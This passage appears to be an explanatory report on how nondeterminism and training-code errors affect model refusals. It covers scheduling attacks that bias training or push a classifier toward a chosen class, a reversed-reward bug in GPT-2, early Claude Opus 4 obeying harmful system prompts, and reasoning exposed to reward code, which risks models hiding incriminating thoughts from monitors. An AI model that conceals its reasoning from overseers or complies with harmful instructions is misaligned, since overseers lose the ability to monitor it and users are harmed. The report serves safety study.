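| Batch size at temperature 0 (Kadadekar) | Rate after manual review | About 0.16% |
| Random seed at temperature 0 (Larsen) | Prompts with inconsistent labels | 9.5% |
| Random seed at temperature 1 (Larsen) | Prompts with inconsistent labels | 19.6% |
| Seed and temperature (Larsen) | Prompts with inconsistent labels | 18% to 28%, depending on the model |

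Kadadekar scored each change of condition separately, while Larsen counted a prompt as changed if any of its answers differed from the others. Larsen also used three labels, so a shift from refusal to partial help counted as a change. But the gap between their results is too large for the counting method to explain. If each of four repeat runs had a 0.51% chance of differing from the first, only about 2% of prompts would show any change.

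Larsen's figure for temperature zero is puzzling because the model should pick the same tokens whatever the seed, so the labels should not vary. Larsen suggests that GPU rounding may be responsible, but did not repeat the test with batch-invariant kernels. The judge may also have contributed, since it could label two nearly identical versions of a borderline answer differently. When Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,040 answers, they disagreed on 11%. The 9.5% is also ambiguous, because Larsen describes it once as the share of prompts with any change and once as the share that are "unstable", which the paper defines more strictly.

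The prompts whose responses changed most were mainly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Responses to prompts with obvious warning words like "bomb" were more stable. Sampling therefore mostly affects requests that the models were not clearly trained to either answer or refuse. Rounding probably affects similar requests, because it changes the output only when two options are almost equally likely. Someone who wants a harmful answer to a borderline request can already ask several times, so rounding adds little risk.

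Sampling noise can hide a small fault's effect on a refusal rate, as it can with a benchmark score. Kadadekar's paired design is more sensitive because it compares two answers to the same prompt with random sampling switched off, but it still needs many prompts. If changes occur at a rate of 0.16%, a test of 1,000 prompts would find one or two, and finding ten would take about 6,000 prompts. For tests at normal temperatures, Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt. The label of a single answer matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.4% of the time, and the majority label of three answers matched it 95% of the time.

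### Choosing the direction of an error

The effects of rounding and accidental races are unintended, but two groups have shown that someone who can influence the timing of parallel operations may be able to choose a particular result.

In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) examined Hogwild-type asynchronous training, which uses no locks. In their scenario, a customer trains a model on a rented server inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor where the server's operator cannot read or alter the weights or training data. But the operating system still decides when each thread runs, so a malicious operator can delay some updates.

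A delayed update was computed for weights that have since changed, so it may be too large or point the wrong way. When threads run at similar speeds, delays stay within the limit that the Hogwild proof assumes, but an attacker can deliberately exceed that limit and choose which updates to delay.

The researchers tested the idea on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A normally trained model gave each label about 10% of the time. Under attack, the model gave a label of the attacker's choice up to about 40% of the time. A cruder version of the attack could erase the accuracy the model had gained in training.

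The training program's developers had deliberately left race conditions in it for speed, so these were not bugs in the usual sense. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast this with AsyncShock, an earlier attack that used thread scheduling to exploit accidental synchronisation bugs in enclave software. Their own result contradicts the assumption that timing errors are random and that later training will average them out.

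The experiment did not involve a language model or refusals. Large language models usually train synchronously, with every GPU waiting for the others at each step, so the same attack would have no stale updates to exploit.

Defences for asynchronous training are incomplete. Having all threads wait for each other after each pass through the data prevents attacks that need long delays, but not one that uses slightly outdated weights. Other methods tolerate a few dishonest workers but do not help when the attacker schedules all of them. A related weakness is that fast workers send more updates and can therefore dominate the result. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving updates from faster workers exponentially less weight. Developers can set the method to ordinary asynchronous training, a synchronous method, or a point in between.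 In the paper's experiments, this sometimes improved training even without an attacker.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied models in use on GPUs that compute sums with atomic additions. The weights and the input stayed the same between runs, so only the rounding differed. Inputs very close to the boundary between two classes sometimes changed class, in some cases only once in a thousand runs.

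They then ran a second program on the same GPU. It didn't access the classifier's data, but it competed for the chip's processors and so changed the order of the additions. By choosing a suitable workload for this program, the researchers could push a simple linear classifier towards the class they wanted at least 82.7% of the time for inputs near the decision boundary. For inputs far enough from the boundary, no order of addition could change the classification.

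They also tested graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, here scientific papers in a citation network. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500, over 100 trained models:

| Input | Fixed order of addition | Ordinary varying order | Order influenced by the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 405 | 405 | 403 |
| Altered to lie close to a class boundary | 316 | 316 | 303 |

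Ordinary variation had almost no effect on the averages, even though the researchers counted an input as wrong if the model got it wrong in any of 10,000 runs. Deliberate variation reduced the number of correct answers on unaltered inputs by two. It had a larger effect on inputs that an attacker had already moved close to a decision boundary. Shanmugavelu and colleagues give the largest drop as 4.6%, but in that case the average number of correct answers fell from 316 to 303, a drop of 2.6 percentage points, or about 4.1% of the original number.

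This is the closest evidence on whether a safety classifier could compute a wrong answer, but it applies only partly. A classifier built like a language model usually has no atomic additions in its forward pass, so a competing program would have fewer ways to affect the result, though the classifier's rounding could still change with the batch size. An attacker would also need a harmful request whose score was already very close to the threshold, and rewording that request would probably be easier than trying to change the rounding.

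### The reversed reward of 2019

The clearest example of a software error that trained a model towards unacceptable output comes from outside kernels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a text in a positive tone. People compared sample continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Training then made highly rated text more likely. It also applied a penalty that grew as the model's text moved away from that of the original GPT-2, which kept the language natural:

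score = reward − penalty

While reorganising the code, a developer introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. By itself this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The paper does not show the code. One reading that fits its account is that the bug reversed the whole score and then reversed the penalty a second time, so that it still worked as intended. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

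| Text | Reward | Penalty | Intended score | Whole score reversed | Reversed, with the penalty restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Offensive | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

Friendly text is meant to score highest. Flipping the sign of the whole score makes gibberish score highest, because the program then rewards unnatural language. Restoring the penalty for unnatural language makes offensive but fluent text score highest.

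OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text human raters scored lowest. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The post calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested letting any rater who saw something wrong halt the training, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

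This was a logic error, and it did so much harm because it pushed every update in the same wrong direction. A typical race condition corrupts a few numbers at irregular times, and the corruption is unrelated to what people rated as bad. The case shows that a small coding mistake can reverse what a model learns from human ratings, but not that a missing synchronization barrier is likely to do the same.

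### Later errors in training code and data

Companies have since disclosed less dramatic mistakes in the documents they publish about new models. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that early versions often obeyed harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. In one set of tests, early versions almost always complied with system prompts to help sell sham medical products.

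While investigating, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It did not believe this was the only cause, and it needed several changes to the training to solve the problem. The final model complied with such prompts about as rarely as earlier Claude models. This is evidence that an error in a training pipeline can weaken refusals, although it is unknown how much the missing data contributed. Anthropic noticed the problem because it tested the model's behaviour directly. The report does not link the problem to a kernel fault.

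Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards a model for how this reasoning looks, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, so Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning hidden from the code that calculates rewards. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to that code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

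*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for repeating a known mistake. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that such errors make safety assessments less trustworthy, but does not think they are the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

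Redwood Research also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring.

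Redwood believes that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger Anthropic error. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random samples all miss it is about one in 4,000. If it affects 0.01%, the same check would find it only about 1% of the time. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample and seeing whether the reward changes. A developer could run this test automatically on many samples, as long as any difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.
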